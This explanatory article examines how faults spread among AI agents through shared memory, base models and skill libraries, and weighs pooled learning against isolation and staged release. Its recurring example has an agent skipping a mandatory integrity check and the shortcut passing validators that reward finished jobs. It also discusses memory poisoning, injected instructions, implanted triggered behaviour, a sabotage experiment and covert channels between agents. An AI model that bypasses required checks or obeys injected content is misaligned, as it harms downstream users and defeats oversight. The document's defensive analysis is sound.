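# How failures spread between AI agents that share memory, models and tools

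## What AI agents share and how far a failure can reach

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. It reads a request, calls a program or opens a file, looks at the result and decides what to do next. Organisations increasingly run many agents side by side, and these agents often share notes, saved procedures, outside services or the same trained model. A mistake can spread through any of these into the work of an agent that had no part in making it.

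An agent's base model is the trained model it runs on, including its numerical weights. In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, $a_i = (m_i, h_i)$, where $m_i$ is the base model and $h_i$ is the harness, which consists of the memory, tools, skills, prompts and workflows around the model. A skill is a saved procedure, in text or code, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. Two agents can have the same base model and still be different agents, because their harnesses give them different roles.

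### How an agent changes itself

A self-evolving agent is one whose own experience updates its memory, skills, workflow or weights and so changes its later behaviour. An assistant that only searches a fixed collection of documents does not qualify. One that writes a note after each task and acts on the note next week does. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that covers 683 papers, divide the state of such an agent at step $t$ into four parts:

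$$\mathcal{A}_t = (\Theta_t, \mathcal{M}_t, \mathcal{T}_t, \mathcal{W}_t)$$

$\Theta_t$ is the base model's weights plus any add-on weights loaded onto it. $\mathcal{M}_t$ is memory and context, $\mathcal{T}_t$ is tools and skills, and $\mathcal{W}_t$ is workflow, including the rules for which agent hands work to which.

To illustrate the update loop, suppose an agent runs data-processing jobs, and its instructions require a file-integrity check before each one. The check compares the file's digital fingerprint with a recorded value to catch corrupted or altered copies. When the check blocks a job, the agent skips the check.

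1. **Act.** The agent takes its goal and what it observes, and produces a trace $\tau_t$, the record of what it did. The skipped check is in the trace.
2. **Receive feedback.** The job finished, so the feedback $f_t$ is good.
3. **Propose.** A mechanism turns the trace and the feedback into a set of candidate updates, $\Delta_t$. One candidate might be a note that skipping the check makes jobs finish. Another might be a note to refresh the recorded fingerprints.
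4. **Select.** A policy picks one candidate, $\delta_t^{\star}$, or none. It relies on an estimate of usefulness, $\hat{u}_t$, and on a condition $c_t$, which stands for the evidence that the update is safe and authorised.
5. **Commit.** An update operator writes the choice into the agent's state, giving $\mathcal{A}_{t+1}$. It can also revise the update, ignore it or put it in quarantine, where it stays inactive until someone or something has checked it.

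The problem arises at selection, where the note's estimated usefulness is high because the job finished. The safety condition covers only the controls that somebody thought to represent, so the note passes if nobody recorded that integrity checks are compulsory for this kind of job. Chen and colleagues make the general point that local success is evidence that an update is useful, but not permission to reuse it more widely.

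They call wider reuse "promotion", meaning that evidence about one episode takes on a role that is more lasting, more general or has more bearing on action. They allow it only if the authorisation covers the new role, the original safety conditions hold in the new setting, the counterevidence has been kept, and the link between the source and anything derived from it can still be recovered. The integrity-check note would probably fail on the counterevidence condition alone, because it omits every time the check caught a bad file. For the spread of failures, the most important kind of promotion is making a private lesson available to other agents.

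The form in which agents share a lesson also matters. Chen and colleagues observe that a memory records what happened, while a skill specifies how to act. Another agent can weigh the report "The job finished after I skipped the check", but if the same lesson is compiled into a skill for running jobs, that agent receives only a procedure that omits the check.

Agents co-evolve when they change one another over time because each one's updates enter stores, tools or models that the others use. Zong and colleagues' strict definition requires at least two units to change and each to put pressure on the other's further change, so exchanging information is not enough. A failure can spread without co-evolution, since it only requires one agent to write something that another reads.

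### Memory stores

A shared memory is a store of notes that several agents can write to and read from. GitHub (2026) describes one in which its code-review agent learns a project's logging format, another agent applies the same format, and a command-line agent later uses it to find the right log file. GitHub creates facts about a code repository only in response to actions by users who have write access to it and have the memory feature switched on, but any user with access to the feature in that repository can read those facts.

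Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, which documents a memory feature for agents that run on the company's Claude models, describes a looser default. A memory store attaches to a session (one run of an agent) as a directory that the agent can read and write unless the operator makes it read-only. Changes made in one session sync to the other sessions that share the store.

New entries in shared memory can become available to other agents within seconds. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) measured this delay on MemClaw, a commercial memory service. They wrote eight facts one at a time and searched for each continuously as soon as it was written. The median time until a search could find the fact was 0.83 seconds and the longest was 1.97 seconds, roughly the duration of one search. In a larger run, agents in the writer's own group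 looked for 40 new facts and found them in 117 of 120 attempts; the researchers attribute the three misses to search ranking. Eight facts on one service are weak evidence for a general figure, but a delay of about a second is too short for a person to check an entry before other agents can find it.

The setting that limits which agents can read an entry can fail. Margalit and colleagues distinguish entries visible to one agent, to a team, to a whole customer account, or under explicit restrictions. When they tested the service, an agent with a credential for one group could fetch another group's entry by its identifier, although the service's rules forbade it. The operator fixed the flaw the next day, and in a repeat test none of 36 such reads succeeded.

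### Base models

Agents that call the same base model all use the same weights. The model's developer trains those weights, and agents do not ordinarily change them. A defect in the weights is present in every agent from the start, so it does not have to spread from one to another.

How a model change reaches a fleet of agents depends on the developer's policy. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model identifier names one fixed set of weights and an updated version gets a new identifier, so the change reaches a fleet when its operator edits the identifier. But for some older models, Anthropic also accepts a short alias that points to the newest dated version, so a fleet that uses the alias can move to new weights without any action by its operator. Anthropic can also change components around the model, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic,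 without changing the identifier, and it says these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

An operator that hosts a model on its own machines makes these decisions itself. If it trains the model further on records of its agents' work, what the agents learned enters the model's weights, and the next update passes it to every agent that uses the model.

### Tools and skill libraries

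A tool is a program that an agent can call, such as a database query or a web search. The tool's operator, who is often outside the organisation that runs the agents, can change it. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to outside services. Its Ruby software kit lets a server's developer notify connected clients after the list of tools changes. That notice is about the list, but the operator of a remote tool can also change what an existing tool does. Agents then get the new behaviour on their next call, even if no one has told them about it.

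A skill library is a collection of skills that many agents retrieve from and some can add to. It falls between the other cases because agents' own experience can feed it, but changes often arrive in rounds. In *SkillClaw* (2026), for example, a central engine periodically revises a shared repository using users' sessions and synchronises it to all agents. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) concludes that such a repository depends on control over how updates spread as well as on their quality. A revised skill affects an agent's work only once the agent selects it for a task.

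### Accidents and poisoning

GitHub lists outdated, incorrect and maliciously injected memories as the biggest concern about its system. The outdated and incorrect ones are accidental faults. Injected memories are the result of poisoning, where someone deliberately places content in a memory store, or in the experience it draws on, to change an agent's later behaviour.

Accidents can happen without any harmful input. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents became less safe while learning from harmless tasks, in experiments of up to 800 update steps, and identifies experience about how to execute tasks as a main cause. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skill distilled from one success can also run again where it no longer fits. Scoring can be at fault too. *Memory Contagion* (2026) describes an evaluator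 that favors long answers. These answers fill the memory store, and a later agent learns the habit from them even though its own evaluator doesn't favor length. The same paper finds that this does not happen in every agent system.

Ding and colleagues note that a poisoned memory can become active after the attacker's session has ended. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one compromised agent can spread malicious knowledge to a population of agents through a shared memory pool. Chen and colleagues discuss a case in which an agent retrieves a poisoned private memory, the system promotes it to shared memory, and agents that never encountered the attack reuse it.

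Both kinds of fault can spread by the same routes, but they need different detection methods. A filter that looks for hostile instructions can catch many poisoned entries, but it is likely to miss the integrity-check note, which reads like practical advice from a colleague.

### What a sandbox does and does not limit

A sandbox restricts which files, networks and programs an agent can access. Whether it also stops content from spreading depends on what the operator connects to it. For example, the memory directory that Anthropic describes is inside the session's sandbox, but what the agent writes there becomes available to every other session that shares the store, even when the sandbox is working correctly.

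Another edition of the same Anthropic documentation warns that if an agent with write access handles untrusted input, such as a web page, instructions hidden in that input could lead it to write malicious content into the store. Later sessions would then read that content as trusted memory. Anthropic suggests read-only access for stores that an agent doesn't need to modify, which limits what can be written to them and is a separate protection from the sandbox.

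Permissions have the same gap. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) observe in *Airlock* that a faulty output can cross from task to task and machine to machine without any downstream agent exceeding its own permissions. An agent that reads and follows the integrity-check note may be acting within its access rights.

### Blast radius, in a fleet of 1,000 agents

The blast radius of a fault is the set of agents, tasks and outside actions that it can affect before someone or something stops it. Zhan and colleagues call the blast radius system-wide when agents that have consumed a faulty output then act on the outside world. *Behind EvoMap* (2026), a study of a network through which agents exchange solutions, instead uses the term for the lines of code that a change modifies.

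Now put the agent that skipped its check into a fleet of 1,000, all connected to one shared memory, and let its note enter the store. Suppose that 30% of the fleet retrieves the lesson and that half of those agents adopt it:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.30 \times 0.50 = 150$$

In this hypothetical example of 1,000 agents, 150 read the note and now skip the check, another 150 read it and carry on as before, and 700 never see it.

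Retrieval depends on who may read the store and how its search ranks entries, while adoption depends on the form of the lesson and how the base model responds to it. If adoption averages one half and the 300 readers decide independently, about 150 will adopt the lesson. If they share a base model and all respond alike, the same average could mean an even chance that all 300 adopt it or none do.

The count of 150 agents understates how far the failure can reach, because each agent may run many jobs on unchecked files and send the results to people or systems outside the fleet.

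Proposals for limiting this reach act at different points. One is to pool the experience of many agents and validate the lessons drawn from it. Proponents expect agents that learn together to correct their errors faster as well. Another is to keep agents separate. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that network structure and memory sharing determine how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. A third approach allows sharing but checks every entry before other agents can rely on it. The last assumes that some faults will get through, so it records which agent used what to trace a fault after it has spread and cut off only the work it affected.

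## The case for pooling what agents learn

Agents that work separately repeat the same mistakes. Wilson (2026), in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, gives everyday examples: a web service signals success but puts an error message in its reply, or one version of a graphics library lacks a shape that programmers expect. An agent may get past such a quirk after several attempts, but most agents forget what they learned when the session ends. The next agent then spends the same time and computing power on the same problem.

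Separate agents also have less evidence about whether a fix works. *SkillClaw*, the Alibaba system that revises a shared skill library from users' sessions, rests on the claim that one user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a fix that suits only that user. Suppose a skill has a fault that shows up at random in 5% of sessions, and each user runs five sessions a day. One user has about a 2% chance of seeing the fault at least twice in a day, the minimum needed to notice a pattern. Eight users who pool their 40 sessions have a 60% chance. If the skill fails for one of them and works for the other seven, they also have reason to suspect that user's set-up first.

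Results for agents that learn from their own work are mixed. *EvoClawBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write reusable skills from their own runs. In one agent framework, one skill-writing workflow raised the model Qwen3.6-Plus's score above its baseline, and another lowered it below. This result fits the argument for pooling, but it doesn't show that more users would have helped.

Supporters of pooling also argue that repairs spread by the same route as faults. When one agent in a pool works out how to fix a bad skill, the others can receive the fix, while an agent outside the pool with the same fault has to find its own.

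### From users' sessions to a new skill

*SkillClaw* turns these arguments into a daily cycle.

1. During the day, the system records each session in full, including every tool call, its result and the user's replies. It needs the intermediate steps because a wrong argument format or a missing check often leaves no sign in the final answer.
2. It groups the sessions by skill. If $\mathcal{K}_i$ is the set of skills that session $\tau_i$ used, the group for skill $s$ is $\mathcal{G}(s) = \{\tau_i \mid s \in \mathcal{K}_i\}$. Sessions that used no skill form their own group, in which the system looks for procedures that the library lacks.
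3. An evolver, which is a language-model agent that edits skills, reads the successes and failures in each group together. It refines the skill, creates a new one or skips. Its instructions tell it to keep whatever successful sessions support and to skip when the evidence is weak.
4. At night, idle user environments run the current skill and the candidate on relevant tasks from that day's sessions. A model compares the results on task success and stable execution.
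5. If the candidate does better, it enters the shared library and every agent has it the next day. If not, the system files it away without deploying it.

Grouping sessions by skill works like a rough experiment. The skill stays the same while the users, tasks and environments vary, so the sessions show where the skill works and where it fails. No person reviews the edits at any point in the cycle.

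### Six days with eight simulated users

The Alibaba team tested the system with eight simulated users over six day-night rounds on WildClawBench, a set of 60 long tasks in six categories. They published results for four of the categories. The last column below shows the number of nights on which the validator accepted new skill text from the evolver.

| Category | Day 1 | Day 6 | Gain in points | Accepted proposals |
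|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 6.33 | 1 of 3 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | 11.82 | 1 of 5 |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | 10.23 | 1 of 6 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00% | 32.00% | 8.00 | 3 of 5 |

The validator rejected proposals on 13 of 19 nights. Some of the edits it accepted were simple. The creative gain came after the validator accepted a skill that checks whether the input files and folders are in place before work starts. The social gain came after a rewrite that turned the skill for summarising workplace messages into strictly ordered steps.

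Not all of the gains followed an edit. Search rose to 30.00% after the validator accepted a skill that confirms a file exists before the agent tries to open it. The later rise to 34.55% came after a night with no new skill text, when the validator retested the unchanged library and got a higher score. The safety score stayed at 24.00% through three nights of accepted edits, then rose to 32.00% after another retest of an unchanged library. (Those edits dealt with failed logins to Git, a code-versioning tool, and with copying repositories, not with refusing harmful requests.)

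The earlier safety edits may have helped, but luck could produce the same pattern. The daily figures never fall, and between rises they stay identical to two decimal places, so each appears to be the best score so far rather than that day's score. If an unchanged library's score varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of six readings would average about 6 points above its true level. I would give the most weight to the three rises that came right after an accepted edit.

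In a smaller test, the system was better at passing on details about the environment than at improving judgement. After one round of revision, the average score on three custom requests rose from 30.4% to 72.5%. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had lacked details such as the output path or format. The score for reading deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

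Neither test compares pooled learning with separate learning. Both use the starting library as the baseline, so the results show that a revised library can beat an unrevised one, but not whether revising it from eight users' sessions works better than revising it from one user's.

### Sharing against separate lines of descent

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison, using coding agents that rewrite their own software. In each round, two parent agents pool their code changes, along with a failed attempt at a task, the log of that attempt and its outcome. Each parent reads the whole pool and produces a revised version of itself. The baseline followed an earlier method, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent learns only from its own ancestors.

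Both methods produced the same number of agents, 60 in the main test, using matched model schedules. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best agent from the sharing method solved 71.0% and the best from the separate lines solved 56.7%. On Polyglot, which tests coding in several languages, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%.

The history of individual tools helps explain the gap. Weng and colleagues identified nine tool improvements that mattered. The best sharing agent had eight of them and the best separate agent had five. Other separate lines had discovered the missing four, but the best separate agent had no way to inherit them. This is good evidence that useful discoveries are lost when lines of agents are kept separate, at least for coding agents in pairs. Sharing may not account for the whole difference in scores, because the new method also selects parents in pairs,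 using a formula that favours agents with an unusual pattern of solved tasks.

The same researchers tested whether repairs spread. They put a bug into one agent's code and paired that agent with a healthy one. Over five trials, the pair needed an average of 1.4 rounds to repair the bug and never more than two. A faulty agent on its own needed an average of 5.0 rounds and always at least four.

That is a real advantage, although the set-up favoured it. The faulty agent always had a healthy partner to copy from, and Weng and colleagues measured how fast the bug disappeared, not whether the healthy partner ever picked it up. The pair can also notice a bug that lowers an agent's scores. But the integrity-check lesson from the fleet example raises the number of finished jobs, so a faulty agent would look like the better one to copy.

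### Who approves what the others inherit

Systems for collective learning differ in what they pass on and in how much stands between one agent's experience and everyone else's.

| Source | What agents share | What decides whether it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| *SkillClaw* | Skills revised from all users' sessions | A model compares old and new skills on the day's tasks |
| Weng and colleagues | Code changes, attempts, logs and outcomes | The revised agent must compile and show basic coding ability |
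| Wilson | Short notes, with their origin and a count of confirmations | Automatic filters, then human reviewers before a note becomes public |

Weng and colleagues set a low bar. On SWE-bench, an agent fails the first screen if it cannot compile or solves none of ten tasks. Their selection formula does more than this screen to limit the influence of weak agents, because they seldom become parents.

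Wilson's proposed system, cq, keeps notes in three tiers: an agent's private store, an organisation's store and a public commons. Agents elsewhere can confirm that a note solved their problem, which raises confidence in it. Software screens for personal data and hostile content, and human reviewers judge whether a note is accurate and general enough to publish. The announcement *cq* describes an early working version with a screen for human review, and *cq exchange* describes a later release with private namespaces and a public commons. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, has built its own service for agents. The idea has caught on, but these sources describe products and plans without measuring whether agents make fewer mistakes.

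### What the nightly test protects

*SkillClaw* makes a strong claim for its validation step: because the system accepts only improvements, the deployed library "does not degrade over time". Write $V(s)$ for a skill's measured result on the validation tasks. The system replaces skill $s$ with candidate $s'$ only if

$$V(s') > V(s)$$

The rule guarantees only that the validator scored each replacement higher than the skill it replaced on that night's tasks. The claim would follow if $V$ were a perfect measure of everything users care about. A lucky run, however, can get a worse skill accepted. A skill can also improve results on the tested tasks but harm them on others, or go out of date when an outside service changes.

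Even an imperfect test can be worth having. *MultiEvoSkill* (2026) describes a skill-revision system with five acceptance checks, including a jury vote, and removing any one of them lowered scores by 1.46 to 14.74 points on three benchmarks. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the released code of *SkillClaw* without the nightly test and with only one agent feeding each library. In a control run on harmless tasks, this version completed a smaller share than any other method on three of four agent systems. Either the missing test or the missing pool of users could explain the result.

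These checks judge skills mainly by how well tasks turn out, so the integrity-check lesson can pass them. Suppose the agents run 20 data jobs in a day, and the current skill requires the check, which blocks three of them. Two of the blocked files are fine but have out-of-date fingerprints, and the third is corrupted. Other sessions in the group skipped the check and finished. The evolver treats successful sessions as evidence of what to keep and failed ones as evidence of what to fix, so it may well propose dropping the check. Its instructions forbid removing capabilities unrelated to the failures, but that rule doesn't protect the check, because the check stopped the jobs.

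It could also reach the right answer, which is to refresh the fingerprints. Pooling helps if another user's session shows that refreshing works. It hurts if several users have out-of-date fingerprints and all get past them by skipping the check, because the shortcut then looks like a general solution. The confirmations in Wilson's design have the same weakness, because each of those users could honestly confirm that the note solved their problem.

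At night the validator runs both skills on the 20 jobs. If it counts completed jobs, the current skill scores 17 and the candidate scores 20, so the bad lesson passes and reaches every agent the next day. A more careful validator might count correct outcomes, including stopping at a corrupted file. The candidate would still win, 19 to 18, because it processes all 19 good files and mishandles only the corrupted one, while the current skill stops correctly at the corrupted file but processes only 17 good ones.

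WildClawBench gives a task zero for a critical error, but a zero on one job would still leave the candidate ahead here. A veto on any skill that lets a corrupted file through, whatever its average score, would stop it. Someone has to write that rule, and the test set has to contain a corrupted file. Since the validation tasks come from the day's sessions, the rule would go untested on any day without a corrupted file.

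The validator may also miss the problem. In the Alibaba trial, one model, Qwen3-Max, ran the agents, edited the skills and judged the candidates. If it treats a finished job as a success when running the agents, it may do the same when judging the candidates. Mao and colleagues describe an extreme case with a different method, SkillOpt, which accepts an edit only if it raises the validation score. When the score rewards completing a harmful task, an edit that makes an agent cause harm more reliably can become permanent. They chose this scoring to study the risk, so the case shows how such a check can fail but not how often it does.

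The acceptance rule can also block repairs. Suppose a user later discovers the corrupted output and the evolver proposes restoring the check. On the same 20 jobs, the repaired skill completes 17 and the faulty one completes 20, so the validator rejects the repair. It will keep rejecting it until someone changes what the test measures.

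## The case for keeping agents separate

A validator that counts finished jobs will keep approving the lesson to skip integrity checks until someone changes what it counts. But if the agent that skipped its check can write only to its own memory, its note reaches no other agent, even if every reviewer would have approved it. The best argument for making isolation the default is that it also stops the spread of faults nobody has recognised yet, which filters and tests aren't designed to catch.

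Ding and colleagues report that poisoned content spreads more easily when agents share memory than when each has its own. They also cite as a warning *Memory Contagion*, which found no safe level of contamination even when an idealised process chose which memories to keep. Removing most of the bad entries may not be enough where contamination spreads this way.

### Five boundaries

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, which surveys research up to June 2026, sorts attacks and defences by the boundary at which separation first fails. It names five:

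- The user-agent boundary separates a user's request from the instructions of the developer and operator. It fails when a user's text gains the authority of those instructions.
- The agent-tool boundary lets a tool extend what an agent can do without controlling what it decides. It can fail before the agent calls anything, because the agent reads the tools' descriptions when it chooses between them.
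- The agent-execution boundary lies between a decision and its effect. It leaves room for a check to delay or block an action, such as deleting a file.
- The agent-agent boundary keeps one agent's message or note from becoming a command to another. The survey treats shared memory mainly as a problem at this boundary.
- The system-environment boundary keeps web pages, emails, documents and retrieved memories in the role of observations, so that an agent doesn't obey text it was only meant to read.

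Content may cross any of these boundaries safely. The survey gives each interface $i$ a contract,

$$\Gamma_i = (T_i, A_i, C_i, S_i)$$

which sets how much trust, authority, capability and state a transfer may carry. State here means what the transfer may leave behind, such as a lasting memory. A violation occurs only when a transfer exceeds the contract.

Suppose that, under the contract, notes between agents are unverified suggestions that cannot override required steps. An agent can read the integrity-check note without violating the contract, as long as it still runs the check. If it skips the check because of the note, it gives the note more authority than $A_i$ allows. If the contract also forbids permanent changes and the agent saves the shortcut as a skill, it exceeds $S_i$ too.

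Such a contract works only if somebody first records that the check is compulsory. A separate memory store is cruder, but it stops the note even if nobody has recorded that rule. The survey suggests that dividing memory and privileges may stay effective longer than generic prompt filtering. However, it reviews other people's work, and it finds that isolation between agents has been studied less systematically than attacks by users or web pages. It is useful for identifying where separation can fail, but it doesn't measure how much separation helps.

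### What each level of separation covers

Ordinary computing already has several kinds of boundary, including the process, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes as an isolated environment for one task, with its own memory addresses, open files and network ports. The agents examined in that paper had no similar boundaries inside them. They kept the results of successive tool calls in one shared context, the text that the model reads before its next step.

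An operator can still confine the whole agent. AGNTCY's *Architecture* describes SHADI, a runtime that fixes an agent's file and network permissions before the process starts, so the agent cannot change them from inside. SHADI does not protect against a compromised kernel, the core of the operating system that controls programs' access to the machine.

A container gives a program its own view of files and other programs, but all containers on a machine use the same kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. One remedy is gVisor, which runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the host. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection. The delay hardly matters there because the model itself takes 500 to 3,000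 milliseconds to respond.

A virtual machine goes further and gives each workload its own kernel. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that include only what the workload needs. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents, reports that most users of such agents run no sandbox, based on what it calls anecdotal evidence.

Network rules limit where an agent can connect, usually with a list of permitted domains. *Sandlock* (2026) argues for rules that also distinguish between request types and between paths on a site, which could let an agent read from a service without posting to it. Withholding credentials limits the agent further. In *Tracekit Box*, the agent's virtual machine holds only a placeholder for a password or key, and a proxy outside the machine inserts the real value only in requests to named hosts.

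Memory can also be divided into a separate store for each user or team. This separation depends on the software that enforces it, as Margalit and colleagues found when an agent fetched another group's entry.

Failure domains are parts of a system that can break without taking the others down. *AGENTREL01-BP02 Establish modular, fault-isolated layers*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, treats the runtime, memory, identity and gateway as separate domains. If calls to memory start to fail, the agent stops waiting and continues with only the current session's context. If one tool is unreliable, the operator turns it off and keeps the rest running.

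This design is mainly for outages. A store that quickly returns the integrity-check note would pass the health checks, and the off switch helps with bad content only after someone notices it.

| Level | What it separates | Memory stores | Base model | Tools and skill libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Running programs and their open files | Local files only | Left open | Local programs only |
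| Container | Files and programs above a common kernel | Local files only | Left open | Local copies only |
| Virtual machine | The whole system, kernel included | Local files only | Left open | Local copies only |
| Network rules | Addresses an agent can reach | Bounded if the rules block the store | Left open | Bounds which remote tools it can reach |
| Credentials | Services that accept its requests | Bounds who can read and write | Left open | Bounds what it can do with a tool |
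| Memory by user or team | Stored notes | Bounded between groups | Left open | Bounded only if each group has its own skills |
| Failure domains | Outages in memory, tools and runtime | Bounds outages, not wrong content | Bounds outages if there is a fallback model | Bounds outages and faults someone has noticed |

None of these levels removes a defect in a base model that the separated agents have in common.

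Operators can also overlook a connection between agents. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which supposedly isolated agents communicated through a shared software cache. The paper advises operators to treat any state that agents share as a communication channel, to separate it where possible, and to log its use.

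### Releasing a change to a few agents first

Staged release separates agents in time by giving a change to a small part of the fleet first. Engineers call this stage a canary release. The operator compares the trial group with the agents still on the old version and withdraws the change if the trial group does worse. Otherwise, more agents receive it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends automatic triggers for withdrawal, such as alerts about leaked data or an unusual pattern of tool calls.

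Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, puts a stricter test before the canary. The operator freezes the candidate so that nobody can tune it to the test, then compares it with existing versions on fresh tasks. Let $\Delta_r$ be the average change in score on measure $r$. The candidate must satisfy

$$\Delta_r \geq \delta_r \text{ for at least one main objective}$$

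$$\Delta_r \geq -\epsilon_r \text{ for every protected capability}$$

Here $\delta_r$ is the smallest gain worth having and $\epsilon_r$ is the largest loss the operator will accept. The candidate must also satisfy fixed rules, such as limits on tool permissions, whatever its scores. If it meets all these conditions, it goes to a few agents as a trial, and it becomes permanent if the trial goes well.

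The method compares main objectives with the current version, but protected capabilities with a fixed earlier one. If each update were allowed to lose up to 2 points against the previous version, ten updates could each pass and together lose 20 points. A fixed baseline would expose the decline. Lonkar supports the method with proofs and a simulation but has not tested it on real agents.

Checking new versions before release matters because a faulty one can otherwise be withdrawn only after it has been used. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) compared the two approaches in a robot system by deliberately introducing worse versions of its skills. One policy tested each version on 30 new episodes before deployment. Another deployed every version and restored the old one if performance dropped far enough. Restoring an old configuration does not undo emails an agent has already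 sent or payments it has already made.

A short trial can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 agents receive a new skill for one day and each runs five sessions. If the skill fails at random in one session out of 1,000, the chance that the trial shows even one failure is

$$1 - 0.999^{250} \approx 22\%$$

After full release, the same fault would appear about five times a day. The operator would have to run the trial for 12 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it once.

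A longer trial doesn't help if the harmful behaviour is never triggered. The survey of isolation describes malicious behaviour that an attacker implants in an agent's workflow and that activates only after a particular pattern of interaction. Until then, the trial group may look exactly like the rest of the fleet. A trial can also miss slow harm, because a corrupted file might cause trouble only when someone uses the results a month later.

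Staged release handles the integrity-check lesson even less well. Agents that skip the check finish more jobs, so the trial group appears to do better and the lesson advances to the next stage. A shared memory could also spoil the comparison. If the 50 trial agents write the shortcut into a store that the other 950 read, the lesson spreads beyond the trial group and the difference between the groups shrinks.

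Conditions may also change during the trial. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that when a model's input data is shifting, the comparison period shifts too, and the new version may have learned from the same corrupted data that prompted the update. Some agents are unsuited to a trial group. *MOSS* (2026) describes an agent tied to one user's sessions, memory and credentials. A canary trial would require moving that state or routing the user to one fixed version, so MOSS instead asks the user to approve the new version and keeps a known-good copy to restore.

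### One store, 20 stores or 1,000

Three layouts of the 1,000-agent fleet illustrate the benefits and drawbacks of separation. In the first, all the agents share one memory store. In the second, the agents are split into 20 groups of 50, and each group has its own store. In the third, every agent has a private store, and reviewers decide which lessons to promote to the whole fleet.

As before, 30% of the agents that can read a bad lesson retrieve it, and half of those adopt it. Each agent runs five sessions a day. The last two columns give the chance that a store collects at least two examples of a random fault in one day.

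| Layout | Greatest reach | Expected adopters | Sessions per store per day | Fault in 5% of sessions | Fault in 0.1% of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store | 1,000 | 150 | 5,000 | Nearly 100% | 96% |
| 20 group stores | 50 | 7.5 | 250 | Nearly 100% | 2.6% |
| Private stores, before promotion | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2% | 0.001% |
| Private stores, after promotion | 1,000 | 150 | 5 | 2% | 0.001% |

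Groups of 50 agents cut a failure's maximum reach by 95% and still gather plenty of evidence about common faults, but they lose most of their power to detect rare ones. Private stores are poor at detecting either kind, so a fleet that uses them relies heavily on the evidence reviewers can combine.

The comparison between groups and private stores depends on the quality of review. If reviewers mistakenly promote a bad lesson with probability $m$, the expected number of affected agents is

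$$150m + 1(1-m)$$

This is lower than the 7.5 for groups when $m$ is below about 4.4%. Even then, a single mistaken promotion exposes all 1,000 agents, while one bad group note exposes at most 50.

These figures count the spread from one origin. If agents in several groups have the same out-of-date fingerprints, each group may discover the shortcut independently. Separation also slows repair, because a group that learns to refresh its fingerprints cannot pass the fix to the other 19. But separation lets investigators compare groups. If only one of the 20 starts producing corrupted results, its store is an obvious place to look.

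### What separation costs

The main objection to isolating agents is that they then cooperate and learn less well. In an extreme case, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave two agents complementary halves of a calculation and a place to store intermediate results, without telling either about the other. When the agents shared a store, both reached the correct answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in another, but they never did when their stores were private.

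Neither agent could solve the task without the other's number, so the result shows only that isolation can block a necessary exchange, not how much it typically hurts performance. The same experiments show that prompts can be an unreliable way to control sharing. One model read another agent's entry in all 50 runs, but in just one after the researchers removed an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting.

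In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) made an early and influential measurement of the conflict between security and cooperation. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one agent an instruction meant to make the group sabotage the lab. They tested five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, with 36 runs for each combination of model and defence.

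Two defences were instructions to be suspicious of unsafe messages. The other two were "vaccines", false memories in which the agent had already handled a malicious request safely. The passive versions taught the agent to refuse such requests, and the active ones also taught it to resist their spread. In a separate experiment with 5,400 trials, the researchers measured cooperation as the share of strange but harmless instructions that agents followed.

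| Defence | Runs without sabotage | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The averages don't show how widely the models differed. Active instructions cut one GPT-4o version's cooperation from 91.7% to 16.7%. They also made GPT-3.5 less secure, as the share of runs without sabotage fell from 86.1% to 66.7%. Peigné and colleagues also acknowledge that following odd instructions is only a rough measure of teamwork.

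Supporters of isolation can fairly reply that this study didn't test isolation. Cooperation fell when agents were told to distrust messages, but the agents could still send one another any message. The vaccines improved security without reducing cooperation on average. The study doesn't show that separate memory stores would preserve cooperation, but it is only weak evidence that they would reduce it.

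Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly in *CoMemBench*. They built 800 workflows in which agents pass results to one another, then varied how much extra memory the agents shared while keeping the model and the rest of the system fixed. To test isolation, they gave an agent one item that did not apply to its task, such as an out-of-date result, and counted how often it still succeeded at a step it could complete without that item.

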